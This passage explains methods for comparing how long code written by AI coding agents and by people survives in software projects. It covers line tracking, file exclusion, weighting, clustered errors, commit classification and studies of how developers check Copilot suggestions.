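A researcher who compares how long two kinds of code last has to make many choices, such as how to track a line of code, which files to leave out and what counts as a change. Each combination of choices is a specification. Most papers report one specification in full and a few variations on it. A specification curve shows the result of every reasonable specification, sorted from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each result marked underneath. Readers can then see whether the results agree and, if they don't, which choices account for the differences.

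Rahman and colleagues combined five sets of lines with three ways of counting code and two definitions of a modification. The sets differ in how the lines were tracked and which files were kept. They compared agent and human code both across all projects and within each project. Some combinations were impossible, which left 44 specifications each for the supervised assistants and Devin.

Each specification produces a hazard ratio against human code and a 95% confidence interval. An interval that includes 1 counts as no difference.

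| | Modified later | No difference | Modified sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised assistants | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Devin | 1 | 40 | 3 |

The curve is more useful for showing which choices change the result than for counting how many analyses support a conclusion. All 88 analyses use the same projects, so they tend to be right or wrong together, and a poor method counts as much as a good one if the researchers include it.

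### Following a line through later commits

Suppose the online shop's delivery function starts on line 40 of its file, and a colleague inserts three lines at the top of the file. The function now starts on line 43, with its text unchanged. Software that tracks code by line number finds different text at line 40 and records a modification. If someone renames the file, the software finds nothing at the old location and records every line as deleted.

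Identity tracking follows the line itself. Rahman and colleagues used Git's reverse blame, which starts at the merge and reports the last commit in which each line still existed, with options that follow code through moves and renames. They then checked that the next commit really had changed the line. They applied both methods to the same sample of about 276,000 lines:

| | By line number | By line identity |
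|---|---|---|
| Human lines modified | 64.5% | 29.0% |
| Supervised assistants' lines modified | 46.8% | 18.3% |
| Devin's lines modified | 63.8% | 34.9% |
| Hazard ratio, supervised assistants | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Hazard ratio, Devin | 0.99 | 1.29 |

To test both methods, one of the researchers read the later history of 300 lines without knowing what the software had recorded. An estimated 35.9% of the modifications recorded by line number were real, compared with 98.7% of those recorded by identity. Identity tracking missed about 7% of real modifications, mostly where the file contained another line with the same text. The check left out files with long or very large histories, so both methods may do worse on those files.

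Tracking errors can bias a comparison between two groups if they affect one more than the other. Line-number tracking added 35.5 percentage points to the modification rate for human code but 28.9 to the rate for Devin's, which made Devin's code look better by comparison. Better tracking changed Devin's hazard ratio, but neither ratio in the table differs significantly from 1.

### Which files and edits count

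Vendored and generated files can distort the comparison even more. The share of human lines that had been modified was 46.5% with these files included and 25.0% without them. Most of the difference came from a single bundled file, which a tool assembles from many source files. Rebuilding such a file can change thousands of lines without anyone reconsidering them.

Nearly all these lines were in human pull requests, so including them makes agent code look much more durable than human code. Across all projects, the hazard ratio was 0.38 for the supervised assistants and 0.39 for Devin with the files included, and about 0.9 for both without them. Comparing code only within the same project reduces this effect for the supervised assistants, whose ratio changes from 0.78 to 0.81 when the files are excluded. Devin's ratio still changes from 0.72 to 1.06, though neither figure is significant.

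Researchers also have to decide whether a cosmetic edit counts as a modification. Of the edits that changed a line's content, 18.8% changed only the spacing. To make an automated check pass, a single commit in the lingo.dev project restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. Counting every edit gives 128 modifications. Rahman and colleagues also tried a structural definition, which counts an edit only if it changes the structure of the surrounding code, for example by adding a condition. By that definition, the commit made 17 modifications.

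Devin's code received more of these cosmetic edits than other code. Among modified lines that the researchers could classify, the first edit left the structure unchanged for 14.2% of Devin's lines and 5.8% of human lines. The structural definition did not reverse the direction of any result, but it affected whether a difference was significant. Within projects, the supervised assistants' ratio was 0.81 and not significant before the change, and 0.72 and significant after it (interval 0.48 to 0.92).

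The structural definition also has a drawback, because it ignores changes to names and fixed values. If the shop's function used a tax rate of 0.02 instead of 0.2, correcting the rate would not count as a modification, even though customers had been paying the wrong price.

### How much one pull request can weigh

Suppose an agent submits one pull request of 1,000 lines and nine pull requests of 10 lines each. Developers later modify 5% of the lines in the large one and 50% of the lines in each small one. If each line counts equally, 50 + 45 = 95 of the 1,090 lines were modified, or 8.7%. If each pull request counts equally, the average modification rate is (5 + 9 × 50) / 10, or 45.5%.

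Devin's code is almost as concentrated in a few large pull requests. One pull request in a project called pdfme added 36,537 lines, 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the study, and developers modified only 4.8% of the lines it added. Outside Devin's five largest pull requests, developers modified 37.5% of the lines. The supervised assistants' code is less concentrated, and developers modified code in the assistants' largest pull requests about as often as code in the rest.

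These are the hazard ratios across all projects, with vendored and generated files removed:

| What counts once | Supervised assistants | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Each line | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Each pull request | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| Each block of consecutive added lines | 0.83 | 1.56 |

Only the supervised assistants' 0.72 and Devin's 1.56 are significant. A block counts as modified once a developer changes any line in it, and most blocks are short, so this measure mainly reflects small pieces of code. In the original study, which compared code within projects, weighting pull requests equally gave Devin the lower ratio rather than the higher one, so the effect of weighting also depends on which code the researchers compare.

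Sampling can unintentionally change how much each pull request counts towards the result. Researchers often analyse only part of a large pull request to save computing time. When Rahman and colleagues sampled at most 20 files from each pull request and 100 lines from each file, Devin's line-level ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.29, because the limits mostly removed lines from the largest pull requests.

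Weighting also affects how much a labelling error changes the results. From an audit of 200 pull requests labelled as human, Rahman and colleagues estimate that 21% came from bots, mostly programs that update the outside software a project relies on. Bots wrote only 676 of the roughly 379,000 lines labelled as human, so removing them hardly changed the results when each line counted once. They could matter much more when each pull request counts once, but the ratios reported for this check give every line equal weight.

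### Comparing code across or within projects

Some projects rewrite their code much faster than others, and developers use different agents in different projects. Devin's code appears in 31 of the 215 projects, and 10 of those also contain code from a supervised assistant. Projects with Devin's code also have more contributors, with a median of nine compared with four in the other projects.

Rahman and colleagues got three ratios for Devin's lines by changing which human lines they compared them with. The ratio was 0.90 using human lines from all projects, 0.62 using human lines pooled from only the 31 projects with Devin's code, and 1.06 when they compared each line only with lines from the same project. None of these ratios differs significantly from 1.

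Comparing within projects is the fairest of the three, because it removes differences in how quickly projects change, but a team still can't assume that the average describes its own project. In the weave project, developers modified 17.2% of the supervised assistants' lines and 93.2% of human lines. In mini-qr, they modified 73.3% of the assistants' lines and 1.3% of human lines, although the assistants wrote only 30 lines there, so one edit could account for much of the 73.3%.

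### A longer window is a different sample

The data end in December 2025, so to follow all the code for at least eight months, Rahman and colleagues had to leave out pull requests merged after April. This removed 142 of Devin's 412 pull requests, including the huge one in pdfme, and 61.7% of Devin's lines.

Devin's line-level ratio across projects then rose from 0.90 to 1.70. The increase came from removing the newer pull requests, and removing the pdfme one alone was enough to raise the ratio to 1.42. The longer follow-up made almost no difference. When the researchers followed the same older pull requests for only 150 days, the ratio was 1.72. The increase is therefore not evidence that Devin's code ages badly or that a five-month study is too short to notice.

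The eight-month test could not be repeated for the supervised assistants because only three of their pull requests were old enough. With a six-month minimum, 760 of the 1,055 pull requests remained, and developers still tended to modify the assistants' code later than human code.

Researchers can also mislead themselves by choosing a time window after looking at the results. Rahman and colleagues found that in the first week after the merge, developers modified Devin's lines sooner than human lines in the same project (hazard ratio 1.72, p = 0.007), but they had picked that week because the survival curves seemed to differ there. They then split the projects into random halves five times, each time choosing the early window using one half and testing it on the other, and the effect never reappeared. The early difference is therefore only a hypothesis, though each half had only about 15 projects,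 so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

### Why lines are not independent

If the shop changes courier and deletes a 500-line file, the data show 500 modifications, but the shop made only one decision. Lines in the same project also share a team, a release schedule and formatting rules. A researcher therefore learns much less from following 500 lines in one project than from following one line in each of 500 projects.

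Standard errors measure the uncertainty in an estimate, and the usual formula assumes that every line of code is independent. Standard errors clustered by project allow for lines in the same project changing together, so the uncertainty depends mainly on how much the results vary between projects. In the line-level analysis, developers modified Devin's code at 0.90 times the rate of human code, and clustering by project widened the 95% interval for that ratio from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89. The first interval suggests that developers modify Devin's code at a slightly lower rate than human code. The second is compatible with anything from less than half the human rate to nearly twice it.

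For each group of agents, 22 specifications compare code across projects. The number of significant verdicts depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard errors:

| Standard errors | Supervised assistants' code modified later | Devin's code modified sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Every line independent | 21 of 22 | 15 of 22 |
| Clustered by pull request | 13 of 22 | 9 of 22 |
| Clustered by project | 13 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

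Clustering by pull request is not enough, because one commit can change code from several pull requests in the same project.

Even with clustering, a few of the 22 results could be significant by chance. Rahman and colleagues checked this with a permutation test. They shuffled the author labels on the pull requests, which breaks any real connection between the author and how long the code lasts, then reran every specification. They repeated this 500 times.

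Fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced as many verdicts in favour of the supervised assistants as the 13 observed. The same was true of the 11 favourable verdicts in the 22 comparisons within projects. For Devin, about 35% of shuffles produced at least three "modified sooner" verdicts. Even the 15 verdicts obtained by treating lines as independent appeared in about 9% of shuffles, so that high count is weaker evidence than it looks.

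In comparisons across projects, there is still a hint that Devin's code is less durable. The median of its 22 ratios was 1.16, and only about 5% of shuffles gave a median at least that far from 1. But this could be due to the projects in which people use Devin. In comparisons within projects, the median was 0.91 and none of the 22 results was significant.

Devin's code may not last as long as human code, even though the study found no significant difference within projects. With only 31 projects, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the hazard ratio were below 0.32 or above 3.13. Developers could be modifying Devin's lines at twice the rate of human-written lines, and the study would probably not detect it.

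### The result for Copilot

For the supervised assistants, the ratio was below 1 in 42 of 44 specifications. Both exceptions combined line-number tracking, the least accurate method, with counting by block. The result also did not depend on any single pull request or project.

Most of the evidence comes from Copilot. In the 53 projects with both Copilot and human code, Copilot's hazard ratio was 0.65, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.95, so at any moment developers were about a third less likely to modify a Copilot line than a human one. The ratios for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code were also below 1, but their intervals all included 1. Rahman and colleagues ran the full specification curve for the four assistants together, so its stability may not hold for Copilot alone. They also did not adjust Copilot's interval for having tested five agents, which makes a significant result by chance more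 likely.

The true effect may be smaller than the estimates suggest, including the statistically significant ratio of 0.72. The within-project comparison for all supervised assistants had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the ratio was below 0.63 or above 1.58. A study too small to detect an effect reliably tends to exaggerate it when it does find one.

Durability may also depend more on the work than on the assistant. The ratio rose only from 0.72 to 0.74 after adjusting for the supervised assistants' larger share of new files and tests, and for each file's age and recent activity. But the researchers couldn't adjust for the type of task, and developers may give Copilot simple jobs that seldom need further work.

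### Two conflicting studies on the same data

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* that human code lasted longer than code from each of the five agents they studied: Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules. They sampled 1,560 commits from each agent and 1,560 from people, usually taking the first commit of a merged pull request. They checked whether every line the commit added was unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks.

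Nearly half of the human commits were fully intact after three days, and humans had the highest share of fully intact commits at all three time points. The differences were small, with Cliff's delta between −0.05 and −0.14. This measure runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when neither group tends to score higher.

Requiring every line to survive makes large commits less likely to count as surviving. In the study, the median pull request was 60 lines for humans and 376 for Claude Code. If each line had an independent 1% chance of changing, a 60-line commit would survive intact 55% of the time and a 376-line commit 2% of the time. The real effect of size would be smaller, since lines often change together. Size also can't explain the result for Codex, whose pull requests were about as small as people's.

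Rahman and colleagues repeated the comparison on their own data, but measured individual lines because they could not identify each pull request's first commit. After three weeks, 81.8% of Claude Code's lines were still unmodified, compared with 88.6% for Devin, 91.7% for people, 93.2% for Codex and 96.1% for Copilot. Human code outlasted code from two of the four agents that both studies cover. When the researchers compared code only within the same project, only Copilot's code differed significantly from human code, and it lasted longer.

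Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from Popescu and colleagues: none of five agents' code needed more follow-up work, relative to its size, than human code. Kraishan defined churn as

churn = 100 × (later commits to the pull request's most-changed file within 90 days) / (lines changed by the pull request).

Claude Code had by far the lowest churn, with a median of 0.5 compared with 5.3 for people. But its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. Churn divides the number of later commits by the size of the pull request, so three later commits would give a churn of 0.6 for a pull request of 495 lines and 5.8 for one of 52. The difference in size alone could therefore produce almost the whole gap. Kraishan found that Claude Code's files received only negligibly fewer later commits than people's. Those commits may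 also have changed parts of the file outside the pull request's own lines.

Kraishan took human pull requests only from projects that also had agent pull requests, but compared them with agent pull requests from many other projects too. Only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests came from the shared projects.

When Rahman and colleagues applied Kraishan's measure to their data, Copilot again had lower churn than people. Claude Code's churn was now slightly higher, although their data included only 31 of its pull requests. Once they accounted for differences between projects, no agent's churn differed significantly from people's.

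Neither exercise replicated the original work exactly, and the data differed, so the original results may be correct for their own samples. Accounting for projects also leaves less data for each comparison, which makes any real difference harder to detect. But both original studies compared code from different projects, so differences between the projects could explain their conflicting rankings as well as differences between the agents could.

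### A checklist for survival studies

Rahman and colleagues end with ten recommendations, which reduce to the following:

- Follow each line's identity through moves and renames, confirm each modification in the commit's diff, and report the result under a second tracking method too.
- Remove vendored and generated files, but keep all the remaining lines of large pull requests.
- Report results both with each line counted once and with each pull request counted once, and state how much of the code comes from the largest pull requests.
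- Report cosmetic edits separately from changes to the code's structure.
- Compare agent and human code within the same projects. State how many projects contain both and how small a difference the study could detect.
- Cluster standard errors by project.
- State how long the study followed the code and which pull requests this excluded. Choose time windows before seeing the results, or test them on other projects.
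- If the study also classifies why developers changed the code, check the labels against human judgement. If it reports who changed the code, explain how it identified them.
- Publish the results of all the reasonable alternatives, not just the preferred one.

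## Persistence as evidence of quality

Persistence is a useful proxy only if code that lasts tends to be better than code that doesn't. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Somebody looked at the code.
2. That person could tell good code from bad.
3. They would have changed bad code.
4. When developers do change code, it is because something was wrong with it.

Code that survives is probably good if someone looked at it, that person was capable, and they would have changed it if it were bad. A team that treats low survival as a bad sign also assumes that good code would have been left alone. All four assumptions fail in some ordinary situations.

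### Code that nobody reads or runs

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in public projects. It found no recorded review for 61.4% of them and reviews only from AI agents for another 22.7%. The remaining 15.9% had a recorded review by a person.

People don't necessarily pay less attention to agent code than to other code in the same project. In projects with both agent and human pull requests, a person reviewed about 30% of the agent ones and 31% of the human ones. But 26% of people's comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on human ones. Many other comments may have said only "thanks" or "looks good to me".

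*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged agent pull requests, of which 79.1% showed no exchange with a reviewer and no commits by one. The developer who requested the code may still have checked it without commenting. Human involvement was visible in 29 of 49 Copilot pull requests but only one of 167 from Codex. Persistence may therefore be better evidence that someone read and approved the code when it comes from Copilot than when it comes from Codex, unless Codex users check the code before they open the pull request.

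Review of agent pull requests has become more common. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), among projects that received agent pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Most of the survival studies follow code that developers merged in the first half of 2025, when it was less safe to assume that anyone had reviewed it.

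Even code that nobody reads gets some scrutiny when it runs, because people notice faults that break something. Dead code, which the program never runs, doesn't get this scrutiny. Suppose the assistant at the online shop writes a function that calculates gift-wrapping charges, and the shop never launches gift wrapping. The function could give the wrong price for every order and still stay in the codebase for years.

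### Faults that readers miss or leave alone

A reader can study code and still miss what is wrong with it. The eight programmers who deleted an unwanted zero, for example, overlooked the remaining error. Poor maintainability is especially hard to see. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that AI-generated code can pass its first tests and score well on measures of structure, yet be hard for people to understand or extend. It says that churn can miss such problems, and suggests that the time needed to modify code after something breaks may be more informative. A team may not discover that code is hard to change until it first has to change it, and until then a persistence measure counts all of that code as surviving.

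Flaws that software can detect can also last. For *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), Liu, Widyasari and colleagues used static analysis, which checks code without running it, before and after each of about 300,000 commits by AI assistants. They found that 22.7% of the issues they could track from these commits were still in the projects' latest versions. Developers may not have noticed the issues that disappeared, because rewriting a function for another reason can also remove its flaws.

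Nearly nine in ten of the issues were "code smells", which may make code harder to maintain but don't break it, and developers may have had higher priorities than fixing them. More serious faults can also survive for a while. In Intel's librealsense project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant without defining it, which caused an error when the program ran. A maintainer fixed it more than three weeks later, so the faulty line would have counted as a success under a two-week churn measure.

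Developers may also recognise bad code and leave it alone for fear of breaking something. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits as the human ones, and the gap narrowed from the fourth month onwards.

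Sawada and colleagues warn that the agents' files may have changed less because they needed less work, because developers avoided files they found hard to understand, or because the projects weren't using them. All three would produce the same commit history. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know whether the program runs the code and whether developers work around it, for example by writing a second delivery function because they are afraid to edit the first.

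SWE-chat also suggests that developers keep code they haven't checked. They kept the most code from sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything, and those sessions had the most security findings per line.

### Good code that changes and bad code that doesn't

Suppose a shop wants to know whether customers would pay for same-day delivery. An agent builds a rough order page in an afternoon. The shop tries it for a week, learns that hardly anyone is interested, and deletes it. None of the code survives, although it did what the shop wanted.

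A business's success can also lead developers to change its code sooner, as they did with the two lines of the delivery function when the shop expanded abroad.

Extensions of this kind are common. In the study by Sawada and colleagues, 21.8% of later commits to the agents' files added features and 11.7% fixed bugs, compared with 15.1% and 16.8% for humans' files. The researchers suggest that the agents' first versions often left out something the project needed. But developers also add features to code because it is a good base to build on, and the commit counts fit either explanation.

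Repairs, however, don't always change the code that was at fault. The maintainer of librealsense corrected Copilot's error by adding the missing definition, so the line that had caused the error could stay as it was. Likewise, when an assistant omits a case, such as the shop's emailed gift vouchers, the repair adds a line. A measure that follows only the original lines misses both kinds of repair.

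### Bug fixes in 182 projects

Knowing why developers changed each line resolves some of these ambiguities. Xia and Miller identified the commit that changed or deleted each line in their 182 projects and classified its purpose. Their software used the types of file changed and the wording of the commit message, and passed unclear cases to a language model.

Each of these projects had at least 10 agent pull requests and 10 human ones. The overall hazard ratio was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so developers could have been modifying agent lines at a rate anywhere from 15% lower to 45% higher than human lines. In the raw totals, 75.8% of agent lines survived, compared with 65.6% of human lines, but the agent lines were generally newer, so developers had had less time to change them.

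The reasons for the changes differed more clearly. To measure this difference, Xia and Miller had to account for competing risks, which are outcomes that prevent one another. For example, if a developer deletes a line to make room for a new feature, nobody can later fix a bug in that line.

Suppose an agent and a person each write 100 lines for the shop. In the first month, a redesign replaces 50 of the person's lines. In the second month, developers fix bugs in 10 of the agent's 100 lines and five of the person's remaining 50. The bug-fix rate among lines still in place at the start of that month is 10% for both. But as a share of all the lines each wrote, the rate is 10% for the agent and 5% for the person.

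A Cox model restricted to corrective changes makes the first comparison, because it stops following a line once something else changes it. The Fine-Gray model is closer to the second. It keeps lines that changed for other reasons in the comparison, so its result reflects cumulative incidence, the share of all lines that corrective changes have ended by a given time. These are the hazard ratios for agent lines against human lines, with 95% intervals:

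| Reason for the change | Cox model | Fine-Gray model |
|---|---|---|
| All corrective changes | 1.49 (1.05–2.12) | 1.46 (1.02–2.08) |
| Bug fixes | 1.51 (1.06–2.16) | 1.45 (1.02–2.07) |
| Security fixes | 1.20 (0.82–1.75) | 1.18 (0.81–1.72) |
| Reverts | 1.42 (0.57–3.54) | 1.39 (0.55–3.49) |

The corrective rate for agent lines is 49% higher than for human lines in the Cox model and 46% higher in the Fine-Gray model. The two estimates are close, so the higher rate can't be mainly a side effect of human lines disappearing sooner for other reasons.

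After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines, a small absolute difference of 13 lines in every 1,000. The evidence for this difference is only moderately strong, because the intervals for corrective changes and bug fixes start barely above 1. But agents also did worse in security scans of the same projects, introducing 14% more Semgrep findings per line of source code than people did, and 51% more of the most serious kind.

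Xia and Miller then estimated a separate hazard ratio for each of 177 projects and looked for project characteristics associated with a higher ratio. The ratio was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. The ratio covers all modifications, not just bug fixes, and the share merged without review includes human pull requests. Review was one of six characteristics that together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

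In projects with little review, developers modified agent code sooner relative to human code, perhaps because they found the problems once they started using it. This association runs against the simplest worry about unread code, which is that it stays in place unnoticed. If that were happening, agent code should last longer in projects with little review.

### Labelling the reason for a change

All of this depends on classifying commits correctly. Rahman and colleagues tested how much the choice of classifier matters, using the 5,303 commits that first modified lines in their 215 projects. They sorted the commits by whether the purpose was to fix a defect, add functionality, improve existing code or prevent future problems. One classifier applied keyword rules to the commit message, and the other three were language models that were given the message and the diff. A researcher labelled 618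 of the commits by hand for comparison.

Two labellers will agree on some commits by luck, so a simple percentage of agreement is too generous. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>),

where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two people each call 25 of 100 commits bug fixes. If they chose at random, they would agree on 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5% of commits. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.6.

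The keyword rules agreed with the researcher's labels at a kappa of only 0.38. The language models reached 0.69 to 0.71, about the same as the 0.68 between the researcher and a second person on 100 commits. The models did just as well when they were given only the commit message, so their advantage didn't come from having access to the code.

The keyword rules mostly erred by labeling too many changes as bug fixes. The message of the lingo.dev commit that restyled 128 of Devin's lines starts with "fix:", so the rules counted it as a bug fix, while two of the three models classified it as an improvement to existing code. Keyword searches can also produce errors that affect only agents, because the keyword "auth" matches part of "Co-authored-by", a label that agents add to their commits. In the data from Rahman and Shihab's earlier study, a search that allowed such partial matches classified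 29.7% of the changes to agent code as preventive, compared with 18.8% for human code.

Language models make mistakes too. The hand-labelled commits show how often a model confuses one type with another, and Rahman and colleagues used those error rates to work back to the likely true shares. The table gives the share of modifying commits that fixed a defect:

| Author of the modified code | Keyword rules | Majority of three models | Majority, corrected for errors |
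|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised assistants | 36.2% | 23.1% | 24.0% (19.8–27.6%) |
| Devin | 30.6% | 23.3% | 24.4% (19.5–29.3%) |
| People | 34.2% | 22.5% | 23.6% (20.6–26.7%) |

After correction, about one in four changes repairs a defect, whether an agent or a person wrote the code. This is strong evidence against the premise that developers change code because something is wrong with it. Some of the other changes may still indicate that the original code was poor, since developers also tidy code that works but is hard to follow. But a survival figure that counts every change mostly reflects changes that don't repair defects.

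In the hand labels alone, the corrective share was 28.1% for the supervised assistants and 21.1% for people. The models' results showed a similar gap in the same 618 commits but none in the thousands of others, so the gap is probably peculiar to that sample.

### Whether agent code needs more fixes

Xia and Miller found a higher rate of corrective changes to agent code, while Rahman and colleagues found that corrective changes make up the same share of all changes. Both findings can be true because the rate measures how soon fixes reach the lines, and the share depends on how many other changes there are. The share also counts each commit once, even if it fixes hundreds of lines.

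Rahman and colleagues therefore repeated the Cox analysis of corrective changes on their own data. The hazard ratio was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with the language models' labels. Neither differs significantly from 1 (p = 0.22 and 0.14), so the results don't confirm the higher rate of corrective changes, but they don't refute it either, because the language models' better labels gave an estimate fairly close to the original 1.49.

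Labelling errors may also affect the original result less than this comparison implies. Xia and Miller reported a kappa of 0.94 between their classifier and one author's labels. This is much better agreement than the keyword rules achieved, although it comes from only 100 commits and a different set of categories.

Counting repairs to whole pull requests can include repairs that change none of the original lines. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes and changed one of the same files within 30 days. Two people checked a sample to see whether the later pull request repaired the earlier one. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the rest, and agreed with a human checker about as well as the two people agreed with each other.

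Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% had a possible fix, but only 4.5% had one that passed the check. For about four-fifths of the pull requests with a possible fix, the later work repaired something else. Counting every later fix to the same file would therefore greatly overstate how often agents' changes were at fault.

Verified fixes were still more common after agent pull requests. In the same projects and months, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39. Overall, 3.7% of agent pull requests and 2.3% of human ones had a verified fix. The comparison doesn't adjust for size, and larger pull requests have more places for bugs. It also provides little evidence about Copilot, whose pull requests had no verified fixes in the shared period, even though most of the evidence that agent code lasts longer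 comes from Copilot.

The two studies that found more repairs used different data and definitions, yet found increases of similar size. On balance, this makes it somewhat likely that agent code needs more bug fixes. Sawada and colleagues, however, counted fewer fixes to agents' files (181) than to the same number of human files (284). This is weaker evidence, because their classifier had a precision of about 78% and a fix to a file may concern lines that somebody added later.

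If the excess is real, its cause is also unknown. Agents may make more mistakes, or developers may give them different tasks. A better test would apply one well-checked classifier to every agent separately and compare similar tasks within the same project. It would also check whether the lines changed in a bug fix were the faulty ones, since developers often make unrelated edits in the same commit.

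### Who changes agent code

Inferring quality from persistence assumes that a person decides which code stays. In code that only agents edit, persistence partly reflects how agents edit. An agent may remove a line because a developer asked for a repair, or because it rewrote the whole function while doing something else. A line may also survive because nobody asked the agent to look at it.

Estimates of how much of this work agents do vary widely:

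| | Sawada and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work counted | Every later commit to a file that an agent created | Commits that first modified agents' lines | Verified fixes to agents' merged pull requests |
| Follow-up | At least six months | At least five months | 30 days |
| Done by people | 83.2% | 87.7% | 27.4% |
| Done by agents or bots | 16.8% | 12.3% | 72.6% |

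The studies disagree mostly because they counted different things. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked at verified fixes, which are a small part of later work on the code, and found that Devin opened 72.7% of those made to its own pull requests. Rahman and colleagues counted every follow-up pull request that modified Devin's lines within 30 days, whatever its purpose, and found that agents accounted for only 25.5%. A developer who finds a fault in an agent's recent work may send the same agent back to repair it, while people do most of the other work.

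The figures for people in the first two columns are probably too high, because those studies identified authors from commits. Codex's commits appear under the developer's own account, and fewer than 2% carry a marker, so its repairs look like a person's work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could recognise Codex because they classified whole pull requests. When Rahman and colleagues also credited agents with commits that name them as co-authors, the human share fell from 87.7% to 83.7%.

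Agents may also now be making more of the changes to agent-written code. In the projects that Xia and Miller followed until May 2026, agents' commits made nearly half of the modifications to agents' lines, including nearly half of the bug fixes. In the earlier cohort, agents made less than a tenth of the modifications, counted by line. The two figures don't measure a trend, because the later study counted co-author labels and chose projects where agents were regularly active, but they suggest that survival reflects human judgement less in projects that rely heavily on agents.

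An agent can also change its own code as part of the original job. Rahman and colleagues found that half of Devin's changes to its own lines came within 2.8 days of the merge, compared with 42 days for Copilot. In a sample of 20 such commits from each agent, 14 of Devin's continued the same task or started the next in a series of similar tasks, while 14 of Copilot's were later maintenance. Some of the early changes to Devin's code may therefore come from splitting one job across several pull requests.

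## How developers spend their time with an assistant

The quality of surviving code depends partly on whether anyone checked it, which Git doesn't record. A developer can produce the same commit after reading every line or none. Session records can at least show how long the checking took.

A researcher can describe a session trajectory as a sequence of states. Each state is an activity, such as typing or waiting for the assistant, with a start and end time. If the states don't overlap or leave gaps, their durations add up to the length of the session. The researcher can then calculate the share of time each activity took and see which activities tend to follow one another.

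At the online shop, for example, a developer might describe a function in a comment (20 seconds), wait for a suggestion (2 seconds), read and accept it (15 seconds), check it against the courier's documentation (60 seconds), and change one line (10 seconds). Reading and checking would take 75 of the 107 seconds, but the file would contain only the comment and the function.

### Programmers who labelled their own recordings

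Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) timed such states in *Reading Between the Lines* for the August 2022 version of Copilot, which offered inline suggestions. The participants were the 21 programmers whose labels later helped to predict acceptance. They worked at a large organisation, and eleven had never used Copilot. Each had up to 20 minutes for a short programming task.

As soon as they finished, the participants watched a recording of their own screen. The labelling tool cut the recording wherever Copilot had shown a suggestion or the programmer had accepted or rejected one. It looped each segment while the programmer chose one of 12 states to describe it. An observer can't tell whether someone who has stopped typing is studying the suggestion or thinking about something else, but the programmer can probably still remember a few minutes later. However, two programmers may use the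 same label differently.

Five of the states arise from working with Copilot: checking a suggestion, putting off the check, waiting for a suggestion, writing a prompt, and editing a suggestion. Six are ordinary programming work, such as writing new code, testing and looking up documentation. In the last state, the programmer is not thinking about the code, which includes being away from the keyboard.

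Programmers spent more time checking suggestions than doing anything else, an average of 22.4% of the session, compared with 14.1% for writing new code. The five Copilot states together took up 51.5% of the session. The true share for checking may have been higher, because each segment could have only one label and typing took priority. If a programmer studied a suggestion and then wrote something else, the whole segment counted as writing.

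These shares don't show how much time Copilot added or saved overall, because nobody did the tasks without it. Some of the time spent on prompts and checking replaced time the programmers would have spent writing code or searching the web. Seventeen of the 21 thought Copilot had helped them finish faster.

### Accepting first and checking later

Programmers accepted a suggestion before checking it 61 times, out of about 350 acceptances. Some wanted to read the code with syntax highlighting, and others wanted to see where a series of one-line suggestions was going before judging it as a whole. The suggestions they accepted unchecked were about as long as the ones they checked first, but they later edited 53% of them, compared with 18% of the others.

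An editor that records only the time between showing a suggestion and the developer accepting it misses any checking done afterward. For suggestions that programmers accepted before checking, the average checking time rose from 3.3 to 15.2 seconds when this later checking was counted. Programmers also went back to 19% of the suggestions they had checked before accepting.

Mozannar and colleagues concluded that acceptance rates are inflated, and recommended counting the accepted suggestions that survive for a period such as ten minutes. This corrects the count, but it still omits the time. Suppose two developers at the shop each see 20 suggestions and spend five seconds on each before deciding:

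| | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Accepted suggestions intact after 10 minutes | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Checking before the decision | 20 × 5 = 100 seconds | 20 × 5 = 100 seconds |
| Checking after acceptance | 8 × 10 = 80 seconds | 8 × 85 = 680 seconds |
| All checking | 3 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Other work | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |
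| Share of the session spent checking | 15% | 43% |

In session B, the suggestions use a courier's service that the developer doesn't know, so she reads the documentation after accepting them. Acceptance, retention and decision time are the same in both sessions, but session B lasts ten minutes longer.

The extra ten minutes don't prove that the assistant helped her less. If she would have needed half an hour to write the same code by hand, 13 minutes of checking still saved her time. She may also have learned how the courier's service works, while the developer in session A may have missed a fault.

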